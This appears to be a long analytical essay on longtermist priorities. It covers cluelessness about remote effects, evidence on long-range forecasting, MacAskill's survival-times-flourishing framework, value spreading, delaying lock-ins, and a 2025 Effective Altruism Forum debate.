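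People who want to do the most good in expectation should act on a tendency even if it is too weak to notice in any one case, but they first have to know that it exists. Telling a 50.1% chance from an even one with reasonable confidence would take about a million independent cases, more than history contains. Claims about weak tendencies therefore have to rest mostly on an understanding of what would cause them.

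### Lenman's argument

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used the unpredictability of remote effects to argue against consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* summarizes his argument. Acts that affect who will exist have massive consequences that nobody can trace. Many of the most important acts do this, and many seemingly trivial acts help to cause them, so the consequences people can foresee are a tiny part of the total. Lenman concludes that consequentialism can't guide anyone's choices. Greaves thinks the worry extends to any plausible moral theory, since all of them give consequences some weight.

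A forum essay that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, replies that ordinary judgements of expected value still hold when there are high stakes we cannot see. Greaves gives a reason to agree in the case of the stranger, since helping is as likely to lead to a tyranny as walking past is. If the probability of tyranny is p either way and the harm is L, the difference in expected harm is (p − p)L, which is zero however large L is.

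The two probabilities have to be exactly equal. If helping raised the probability of a permanent tyranny by even one in a billion, and the tyranny would ruin 10^16 lives, the expected harm would be ten million ruined lives. Lenman denies that anyone is entitled to assume exact equality. The assumption relies on the principle of indifference, which is that people should give possibilities the same probability when they have no more evidence for one than for another. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. Someone who hasn't seen a book might give it a 50% chance of being red, because it is either red or not, or a 10% chance, because there are ten colours it could be.

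Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but she thinks people need some version of it. For example, doctors need starting probabilities to interpret a medical trial, and they usually choose ones that favour no particular result. The principle also seems safe in the case of the stranger, though not in the case of the colours of books, because only the first has possibilities that pair up naturally. Every story in which helping the stranger leads to disaster has an exact counterpart in which walking past leads to disaster.

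### Reasons that point in opposite directions

Greaves calls cases like that of the stranger simple cluelessness, and she thinks they leave expected value unchanged. She worries more about complex cluelessness, where there are reasons to expect an act's unforeseen effects to be systematically better than the alternative's, other reasons to expect them to be systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh the two.

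Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. The standard estimate of its benefits counts only the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent. But those children may later have children of their own, and lower child mortality may also change how many children other families have. The total effect on population could matter more than the benefit to the children themselves, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. People may also put less pressure on their governments to provide health care if foreign donors pay for it.

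These arguments don't come in matching pairs, so there is no reason to think they cancel exactly. Greaves tentatively suggests that people in this position should use a range of probabilities instead of a single probability. Suppose the reasonable estimates of what a donation achieves run from −2 to +6, and keeping the money is worth 0. A permissive rule allows any option unless some alternative is better on every estimate, so it allows both giving and not giving. A stricter rule allows an option only if no alternative is better on any estimate, so it forbids both.

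In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen (2020) argues that the permissive rule conflicts with many of the rankings of good causes that effective altruists have proposed. If the range of estimates for each cause includes results better and worse than the others, the rule can't rank them. Greaves also considers the sceptical reply that people should just settle on the probabilities that seem best to them and act on them. The discussion note *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues instead that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

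### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

All of this assumes that people can at least list the possibilities. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that they can't. Some outcomes have never occurred to anyone, and those that have are too vague to evaluate precisely. "AI systems take over", for example, covers a huge variety of worlds. He calls this problem unawareness, and his argument has three premises:

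- To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would prefer it.
- If our understanding of the consequences is vague enough, we have no such reason, even as a best guess.
- Our understanding of the consequences of every act, across all of space and time, is that vague.

It follows that impartial concern for everyone's good gives nobody a reason to prefer one act to another. DiGiovanni thinks people can still be guided by honesty or compassion, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters. But if he is right, the argument undermines the impartial case for preventing extinction as well as for improving institutions.

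One reply is that unknown good and bad effects should cancel in expectation, as they do for the stranger. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new effect should change what people expect of the undiscovered ones. For example, if researchers had found ten overlooked effects of a policy and eight were harmful, it would be strange to assume that the effects still undiscovered were perfectly balanced. But the researchers might have looked harder for harms than for benefits, so it would also be hard to say how far from balanced the undiscovered effects were.

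This answer is strongest when people have already made some discoveries. Before then, knowing that a discovery would upset the balance doesn't show that assuming a balance was wrong. Similarly, a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, although seeing how it landed changes that probability to 0 or 1.

Another reply is that people make sensible decisions every day without thinking of every possibility. DiGiovanni says they can trust their judgement when they understand the mechanisms deeply and have succeeded consistently in similar cases. He thinks neither condition holds for the far future. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a critique published on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that it is unclear at what point understanding becomes too vague to support a best guess.

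Another proposal is to ignore whatever we are clueless about. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) describes a version that sets aside everyone for whom it is indeterminate which option is better, then compares the options for everyone else. In the bednet case, that might leave mainly the children at risk of malaria. The method would give people a reason to act, but it would usually favour near-term causes.

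The most promising objection is that judgements about the far future might be slightly better than guesses. If someone were right 51% of the time and the stakes were always equal, following their judgement would gain 2% of the stakes on average, which is a lot if the stakes are astronomical. But if they were right only 49% of the time, following it would lose just as much. We therefore need evidence that the judgements are better than chance, and the closest available evidence comes from forecasts people made decades ago.

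### Forecasts over 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people to forecast slow political changes, many of which nobody could check until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. The 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes, including secessions. Participants had only about a minute for each country.

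The researchers used Brier scores, which measure the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Their benchmark was a rule that gave every country the same probability, set in hindsight to match how often changes occurred.

| Forecast | Benchmark | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
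| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The experts on nuclear weapons still showed skill at 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the others, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, expertise made no significant difference, and errors grew with the forecast horizon about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons. By 25 years, the border forecasts were only slightly better than the benchmark.

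Tetlock and colleagues describe their samples as small and say they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. The experts also considered nuclear war less likely than the non-experts did, so they would have scored worse on that question if a war had broken out. Forecasters can therefore do well for decades and still be badly wrong about a rare catastrophe that may matter more than everything else they forecast.

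*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2026) tested six statistical models on 136 historical series and found that economic forecasts could be well calibrated up to 25 years ahead, but not 50. A forecast is well calibrated if its ranges contain the true value about as often as they should. This can be easier than predicting a direction. One of the successful models was a random walk, which in its simplest form predicts no change from today's value, with ranges that widen over time.

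Other records are hard to use. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), found little to learn from past exercises, partly because many of the forecasts were too vague to check. One exception it quotes is a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion. Population changes slowly, and many of the people alive in 2000 had already been born when the forecast was made.

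### From decades to centuries

None of these studies measures how well people can predict the effects of their own actions, which is what matters most to longtermists. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) come closer by examining forecasts of the results of 100 research projects. They found that average forecasts predicted treatment effects quite well but were too high, and that more confident forecasters were less accurate.

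The economist David Rhys Bernard studied longer horizons in a post for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. His data came from eight randomised trials of programmes such as cash grants in Uganda and deworming in Kenya. He used a statistical method to predict each programme's later effects from its early results, then compared the predictions with what happened. Over horizons of 1 to 20 years, the errors grew gradually and roughly linearly.

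He then asked how much weight a rational person should give to a forecast as it looks further ahead. Suppose the person begins by expecting no effect, with a variance of σ² around that expectation, and the forecast's error has a variance of s²(t) at t years. The forecast then gets a weight of:

w(t) = σ² / (σ² + s²(t))

If Bernard's trend continued, the weight would fall to 10% after 561 years according to the post's summary, or after 1,600 years according to its introduction. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the 20 years of data, and Bernard warns that other reasonable assumptions give very different results.

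Even on the shorter figure, the weight falls slowly enough for the distant future to matter. If a programme seemed likely to do the same amount of good every year for a million years, its total value after this adjustment would equal about 600 years of the forecast benefit. Roughly 70% of that value would come after the first thousand years. But the model assumes that the forecasts have no systematic bias and that the person starts out expecting no effect. Under those assumptions, growing error shrinks an estimate towards zero but never changes its sign, so the model doesn't address complex cluelessness, which is the worry that the sign is wrong.

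According to the forum essay *Bridging Data and Humanity*, Bernard and Eva Vivalt argue in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* that forecasts over decades or centuries face serious obstacles, including incomplete data and systems in which small changes can have disproportionate effects. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues for modesty in "Coping with Myopia".

People can take the far future into account even if they can't predict very far ahead. Those who can see 25 years ahead could try to leave their successors with the knowledge and freedom to look another 25 years ahead. This would work as long as nobody made an irreversible mistake in the meantime. It also assumes that people with more knowledge and freedom tend to make better choices.

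### Whether broad improvements help on average

Beckstead relied on a similar assumption when he recommended better education, science and politics. He thought these would produce many good effects that nobody could predict individually. In the same way, a swimming teacher can't tell which pupil will fall into a river, but she can be confident that her lessons will save lives on average.

Her confidence is justified because swimming helps in nearly every accident of that kind. Broad improvements would work the same way if future generations faced many problems that better-informed or more cooperative people usually solved better. Those people would also need to want good outcomes, and the improvement would have to last until the problems arose, or help create something else that lasted that long.

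The argument fails if the abilities that solve problems also create them. Suppose better scientific education makes people 10% more likely to stop a man-made plague, but also makes the threat of one 10% more likely. If the chance of a threat was 10% and the chance of stopping it was 50%, the risk of a plague falls from 5% to 4.95%. If the chance of stopping it was only 20%, the risk rises from 8% to 8.58%. The same improvement can therefore be good or bad, depending on how well people can already protect themselves.

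This makes some broad improvements more promising than others. Education that increases technical ability is close to complex cluelessness. Greater honesty in public debate, or more concern for people without power, seems less likely to help someone build a weapon. But even these could do harm. For example, concern for one group could lead people to support a government that later oppresses everyone else.

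Historical evidence could count against Beckstead's suggestion. If, after allowing for wealth, societies with better education or more open politics had no better record of avoiding wars or correcting injustices, it would be hard to believe that such improvements generally help. A better record would be encouraging, but it would cover only centuries in which humans held power and no single mistake could affect everyone permanently.

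### Whether extinction is a special case

The case for preventing extinction also depends on a judgement about the quality of the far future, although it does not require predicting in detail what a surviving civilisation will be like. As Forethought describes the usual reasoning, it is enough to believe that the future will be good on balance, provided that any civilisation that might replace ours would not be much better. Whether the future will be good depends on whether happiness will outweigh suffering, how people will treat animals and digital minds, and whether anyone will carry out terrible threats.

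Judging political systems requires different information. Suppose AI is about to make the world's institutions permanent, and they are equally likely to be mostly democratic or mostly autocratic. Suppose also that a good future is worth +1, a bad one −x, and extinction 0. If the chance of a bad future is 5% under democracy and 15% under autocracy, the overall chance is 10%.

| Badness of a bad future (x) | Gain from surviving instead of going extinct | Gain from democracy instead of autocracy |
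|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | −1.1 | 2.1 |

Whether survival is worthwhile depends on how bad the bad futures are. Democracy is better in every row because it makes those futures less likely. Someone who had no idea whether the future would be good on balance could still reasonably prefer democracy. Much of what makes the far future hard to evaluate, such as whether digital minds can suffer, affects both systems and may partly cancel out when comparing them.

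However, this result depends entirely on the assumption that democracy makes bad futures less likely. In its favour, people who suffer from a democratic government's mistakes can vote against it, and one cruel ruler can't decide everything. But votes don't protect animals or anyone else who can't vote, and a majority might permanently adopt a popular mistake. Autocrats could make either error too, with less to stop them, so the case for democracy looks stronger. If the two probabilities were swapped, though, every gain in the last column would become a loss of the same size.

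Extinction is easier to assess in other ways. If nobody replaces us, the future is empty and its value is known, while a democratic constitution might come to mean something quite different after a thousand years. We can also usually be more confident that a project reduces the risk of extinction than that it makes a good political system more likely to last. Mapping asteroids is one of the clearest examples of a project that reduces extinction risk.

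Even the size of the risk from AI is disputed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree that reducing it would be good, but it may be hard to know which projects reduce it. For example, a safety method that made AI systems more reliable might also encourage companies to deploy dangerous ones sooner.

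If institutions become permanent around the middle of this century, people need to predict only how their actions will affect the next few decades, not a million years of events, and then judge which of the resulting worlds would be better. Tetlock's experts showed some skill at forecasting over a similar period, but they were forecasting slow changes in a fairly stable world. In the decades before institutions become permanent, change might be faster and the world less stable.

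## What follows for choosing which risks to reduce

Almost everyone who cares about the far future would like fewer asteroid strikes and fewer dictators, but the three views imply different priorities. The table ranks five actions under each view. It assumes that equal effort would solve an equal share of each problem, which is unlikely to be true but lets us compare how much the problems matter before considering how easy they are to solve.

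| Action | Futures are very good or nearly worthless | The future varies by degrees | Everything except extinction washes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid defence | 5th. It clearly helps, but very little risk remains. | 5th. It protects good and mediocre futures alike, but very little risk remains. | 1st. It prevents the one kind of loss that lasts. |
| Preventing AI takeover | 1st. A takeover would probably leave a future worth almost nothing. | Joint 1st. A takeover could lose most of the future's value, depending on what the machines did. | 2nd. Machines would carry on a civilisation, so this matters only if theirs is more likely to die out. |
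| Preventing a permanent autocracy | 2nd. It matters if the autocracy would destroy nearly everything of value. | Joint 1st. Even a mild autocracy would make everything after it worse. | Joint 3rd. The autocracy will fall anyway, so this matters only if autocrats make a final war more likely. |
| Delaying the allocation of space resources | 4th. It matters only if a hasty division would waste nearly everything. | 3rd. Each group's share affects the total, and first claims may last. | 5th. Claims won't last, and delay keeps everyone on one planet for longer. |
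| Promoting better values | 3rd. Better values make the good extreme more likely. | 4th. Small improvements count, but they must survive until values become permanent. | Joint 3rd. Values drift, so this matters only if it makes a final war less likely. |

Several of these rankings are debatable. For example, someone who expects the future to reach one of two extremes might rank values first if reaching the good extreme depends on survivors choosing the best use of resources.

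Asteroid defence comes last in two columns because, on Thorstad's inputs, a large asteroid has only about a one-in-six-billion chance of causing extinction in any century. Its first place in the last column could easily change for the same reason. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI takeover this century. If a machine civilisation's chance of dying out were higher than a human one's by even one in 60 million, preventing the takeover would do as much for survival as removing the whole asteroid risk. But machines might be hardier than people, in which case a persistence sceptic would have a reason to let them take over.

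### Surviving multiplied by flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that the quality of surviving futures deserves about as much attention as survival. He treats the value of the future as roughly the product of two numbers:

EV ≈ S × F

S, for Surviving, is the chance that no catastrophe this century fixes the future's value near zero. F, for Flourishing, is the average value of the future if we survive, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. The formula is related to, but simpler than, the one that splits an action's value into existential and trajectory impact.

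MacAskill gives an example, close to his own views, in which the chance of survival (S) is 80% and the value of the future if we survive (F) is 10% of the best possible. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best possible. Removing all risk to survival would raise that to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

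Making survival certain would add F(1 − S), and making flourishing perfect would add S(1 − F). The second is larger whenever S is larger than F, so there is more to gain from raising whichever number is further from its maximum. In the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill notes that if F is 10%, perfect flourishing adds more as long as the risk of existential catastrophe is below 90%, though the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises.

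*The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025), a longer version of the argument, considers a range of values for S and F. If S is 65% and F is 50%, flourishing has 1.9 times as much room for improvement as survival. If S is 99% and F is 1%, it has 9,801 times as much. The second figure is so large because it compares equal percentage cuts in two shortfalls of very different sizes. Removing 1% of a 1% risk lowers it by a hundredth of a percentage point, while removing 1% of a 99% shortfall raises F by almost a whole point. In that case, raising F by one percentage point is worth 99 times as much as raising S by one point.

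MacAskill and Trammell also argue that the worlds people save are likely to be worse than average. Suppose our world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and survivors would achieve 19% of what they could. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and survivors would achieve 1%. The average risk is 20% and the average F is 10%, as before. But 95% of the risk comes from the badly run case, so a rescued future would achieve only 1.9% of what it could on average. Saving the world would be about a fifth as valuable as it first seemed.

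These numbers are invented, and the connection could run the other way. A world where AI advances very quickly might be both more dangerous and able to produce more value with the same computers. MacAskill and Trammell think this effect is probably weaker, but admit that this is debatable.

F can be low even if the future's value doesn't vary by degrees. F would be about 10%, for example, if one surviving future in ten were perfect and the other nine were worth almost nothing. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as a failure to survive only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so a permanent dictatorship worth 1% of the best feasible future counts as survival. Bostrom would call the same dictatorship an existential catastrophe. Someone following Maxipok could therefore accept that F is 10% and do much of the work that MacAskill recommends, but describe it as preventing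 existential catastrophe.

### Room for improvement is not tractability

A problem is tractable if extra effort makes real progress on it. Suppose S is 80%, F is 10%, and a grant could remove either 1% of the risk to survival or 0.01% of the shortfall in flourishing. The first option adds 0.0002 to the value of the future and the second adds 0.000072. Reducing the risk is almost three times as good because it is more tractable, even though flourishing has 36 times as much room for improvement.

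MacAskill and Trammell guess that the shortfall in flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as the risk to survival. They also guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these roughly cancel. Taken literally, their guesses would make flourishing about 100 times as good a cause as survival. They conclude only that it is at least "in the same ballpark", and MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his position.

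MacAskill and Trammell argue that improving the far future is more neglected than ensuring survival, partly because people will pay to stay alive. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would together pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Few people would pay anything to ensure that distant galaxies are used well. One reader objected that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease, and another that the $10 million figure was designed for much smaller trade-offs. MacAskill and Trammell also accept an awkward consequence of their argument, which is that if people already want to survive, it may be easier to persuade them to pay for survival than to make them care about galaxies.

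We know much less about what each of the five kinds of work costs than the guesses above might suggest.

- **Asteroid defence** is the only one with a clear price. The Space Guard Survey cost $70 million, and one country could pay for it alone.
- **Preventing AI takeover** has become easier to fund. MacAskill and Trammell recall a time when donors had almost nowhere to give outside two institutes, and say there are now dozens of good organisations.
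- **Preventing autocracy** attracts plenty of attention in general, but few people work on coups that use AI. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* expects superintelligence to concentrate power because human labour will lose its value and those who can buy the most computing power will have the most capable AI.
- **Delaying space allocation** is very neglected. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that governments don't discuss it seriously because they think rapid expansion into space within 10 to 30 years is extremely unlikely.
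- **Promoting better values** covers too many activities to have one budget. A participant in *Discussion Thread* cited an estimate that the whole world spends less than $200 million a year on advocacy for farmed animals.

Low spending can mean that good opportunities remain, or that people looked and found none. Only the asteroid figure comes with an estimate of how much risk the money removed.

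Work on flourishing may be harder than work on survival. A company can fund alignment research by itself, and a foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rights for AI systems or rules for settling space need laws and often treaties. Some people would lose from these changes and oppose them. Many of the decisions also lie years ahead, so early work may be irrelevant. But new fields take years to become useful, and MacAskill and Trammell think this work looks better if AGI is at least three years away.

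Their most persuasive reason for hope is that AI safety once looked as unpromising, and they admit they were very sceptical of it. But we remember AI safety because it grew, and a fair test would also include the fields that looked unpromising at the same time and still do.

They add that tractability usually varies less than people fear. If each doubling of resources solved only 1% of a problem, solving 10% would take a thousandfold increase, and they think few problems that people can work on are much harder than that. This argument is more convincing for problems like disease than for political contests, where progress may lead opponents to spend more.

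### Whether to spread values

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, argued in *Values Spreading Is Often More Important than Extinction Risk* (2013) that people with unusual values often have more to gain from spreading them than from preventing extinction.

A calculation like MacAskill's shows why a group with unusual values might prefer spreading them to reducing the risk of extinction. Suppose civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving, and the group will control 1% of its resources if it does. If the group sees value only in how it would use its own share, it expects the future to achieve 0.8% of its potential. Removing every risk of extinction would raise this to 1%, while doubling the group's share would raise it to 1.6%. The case for spreading values is even stronger for people who expect a surviving civilisation to cause enormous suffering, because they could consider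 survival worse than extinction.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano took the other side in *Against Moral Advocacy* (2013). One of his concerns was that spreading values is largely zero-sum, since one group gains influence only if another loses it. Suppose two equally strong groups each spend a million dollars trying to win people over from the other. Their efforts cancel, and both would have done better to agree on a truce and spend the two million on dangers that threaten both.

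A contest for influence can be zero-sum even when one outcome is better than the other. Abolitionists gained influence as slaveholders lost it, and it mattered enormously which side won. Christiano's concern therefore applies most to people who think their rivals are about as likely to be right as they are.

Moral uncertainty gives many people a reason to hesitate before trying to shape the future. A voter in *Discussion Thread* was uncomfortable doing more than making sure the future exists, because ideals that seemed fine a century ago would probably look bad today. Another participant replied that if future values are going to look bad to us, we also have less reason to save the future. That doesn't follow if we expect later people to improve on our values, because we then have good reason both to save the future and to avoid fixing its values now.

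In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant described trajectory changes, in deliberately cynical terms, as "longterm power grabs". They added that hardly anyone competes for power over the distant future, because people care so much more about the present. On this view, the most promising changes redistribute power only later, so that they don't threaten anyone powerful today.

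Some work on values could benefit nearly everyone. Forethought recommends widespread moral reflection and debate before any lock-in, and people with opposing views might support this if each side expects to win the argument. But even this project isn't neutral, because believers who think doubt is a sin will see a long period of open debate as a threat.

### Delaying and improving lock-ins

Forethought proposes replacing Maxipok with a rule that people should try to delay or prevent harmful lock-ins, and improve any that do happen. Under this rule, preventing extinction still matters, but so does preventing or improving a constitution that would make everything 5% worse.

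Making laws and institutions expire unless people renew them can delay a lock-in. Forethought cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

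Countries could treat space in the same way. They might agree to limits on claiming resources that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's, or require international agreement before anyone claims anything beyond the solar system. Forethought thinks the second rule might meet little opposition today. But if it passes because nobody cares about other stars, it may not last once people can reach them.

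There are two objections to such agreements. One participant in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* said that space governance has looked very intractable, given the lack of space treaties. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that nobody knows what the world will be like after AGI, so a treaty made now could get in the way of a better one written later with the help of superintelligent AI. An expiry date would reduce this danger, but it would also let the most powerful country leave just when the treaty began to matter.

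Improving a lock-in means influencing what gets locked in. For example, several countries could develop AGI together so that no single one controls it, or governments could buy military AI from several companies so that no one supplier could build in a secret loyalty. But Forethought warns that some ways of sharing power more widely could contribute to an international arms race.

To decide which issues deserve attention, Forethought suggests looking for "grand challenges", events where people's decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. Suppose a new world institution has a one-in-ten chance of becoming permanent, and its design could then make the future 1% better. The choice of design would just meet the threshold. The asteroid risk falls short by a factor of about six million. Asteroid surveys may still be worth funding, because the threshold measures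 the size of a problem and leaves out the cost of solving it.

Cotton-Barratt objected that Maxipok is only a heuristic, so it makes little sense to call it false. A heuristic will sometimes give the wrong answer, and we should judge it by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules people could follow. Strong World Government shows that Maxipok can fail, but not that it fails often.

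He also complained that Forethought hasn't shown that people who pursue its suggestions would do better. The broader rule requires them to judge how an action would affect the quality of the far future, and they may judge badly. Suppose reducing existential risk is always worth 1 unit, while a proposed reform is worth 3 units one time in ten and −1 otherwise. Someone who always recognised the good reforms, and otherwise reduced risk, would average 1.2 units, compared with 1 for a follower of Maxipok. If they also mistook 20% of the bad reforms for good ones, their average would fall to 0.84. In this example, the broader rule is better only if they mistake less than about 11% of the bad reforms for good ones.

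Another commenter pointed out that survival is easier to agree on than any particular future. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that could end the world, but they would struggle to agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent. This is a stronger objection to trying to improve lock-ins than to trying to delay them, since rivals can agree to wait without agreeing on what should happen afterwards. Delay still favours some countries over others, because the one best placed to claim space resources gives up the most by waiting.

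### The debate week of March 2025

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a public debate on whether the next talented person or funder would do more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". Users placed their avatars on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and could attach a comment (Tremlett, 2025, *Announcing*). The organisers, who also invited posts and arranged the symposium, asked about extra effort rather than the total importance of each goal so that voters would have to consider tractability.

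The organisers used "extinction" to mean the end of all Earth-originating intelligent life, so preventing permanent dictatorships, futures full of suffering and many AI takeovers counted as improving the future. This made many votes hard to interpret. Cotton-Barratt, for example, thought AI risk deserved the most attention but voted against the statement, and another user thought he had put his avatar at the wrong end.

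The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt said his answer would depend on whether an AI takeover that left humans alive counted as extinction. He guessed that only about a third of takeovers would kill nearly everyone. He also thought a takeover by misaligned AI would be worse than the destruction of all life on Earth, because aliens might otherwise settle much of the space the AI would take and use it better.

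The organisers' closing post, *Best of*, showed the final vote as an image, without an average or a count. Some voters gave their reasons in the comments in *Discussion Thread*. Several favoured preventing extinction because they doubted that anyone could improve the far future in other ways. One thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. A voter on the other side argued that everyone already has a reason to fear extinction, while few people are planning for a world where AGI is common. A reader replied that nearly every political movement tries to steer humanity somewhere better. Some voters thought the future would be bad on balance, and one said he had no idea how to answer.

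We can't learn from a vote like this which priority is right, or even what most forum users believe, because people chose whether to take part. If users were evenly divided but those who disagreed were twice as likely to vote, two-thirds of the votes would be against the statement. The voters had also read many of the same authors, so a large majority might reflect only a few arguments. The comments are still useful because they record which considerations changed people's answers, and tractability came up repeatedly. *Existential Choices Debate Week* also quotes a post saying that people kept asking what anyone could do to make the future better.

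In *jackva's quick takes*, a forum user argued that it is a mistake to weigh preventing extinction against improving the future, because few projects predictably serve one goal rather than the other, and publicly trading extinction against other losses could alienate people. The first objection is fair for work on AI takeover, which could prevent extinction and also improve the futures in which people survive. It is less fair for mapping asteroids, which does almost nothing for the quality of a surviving civilisation, or for dividing up distant galaxies, which matters only if somebody survives to reach them.
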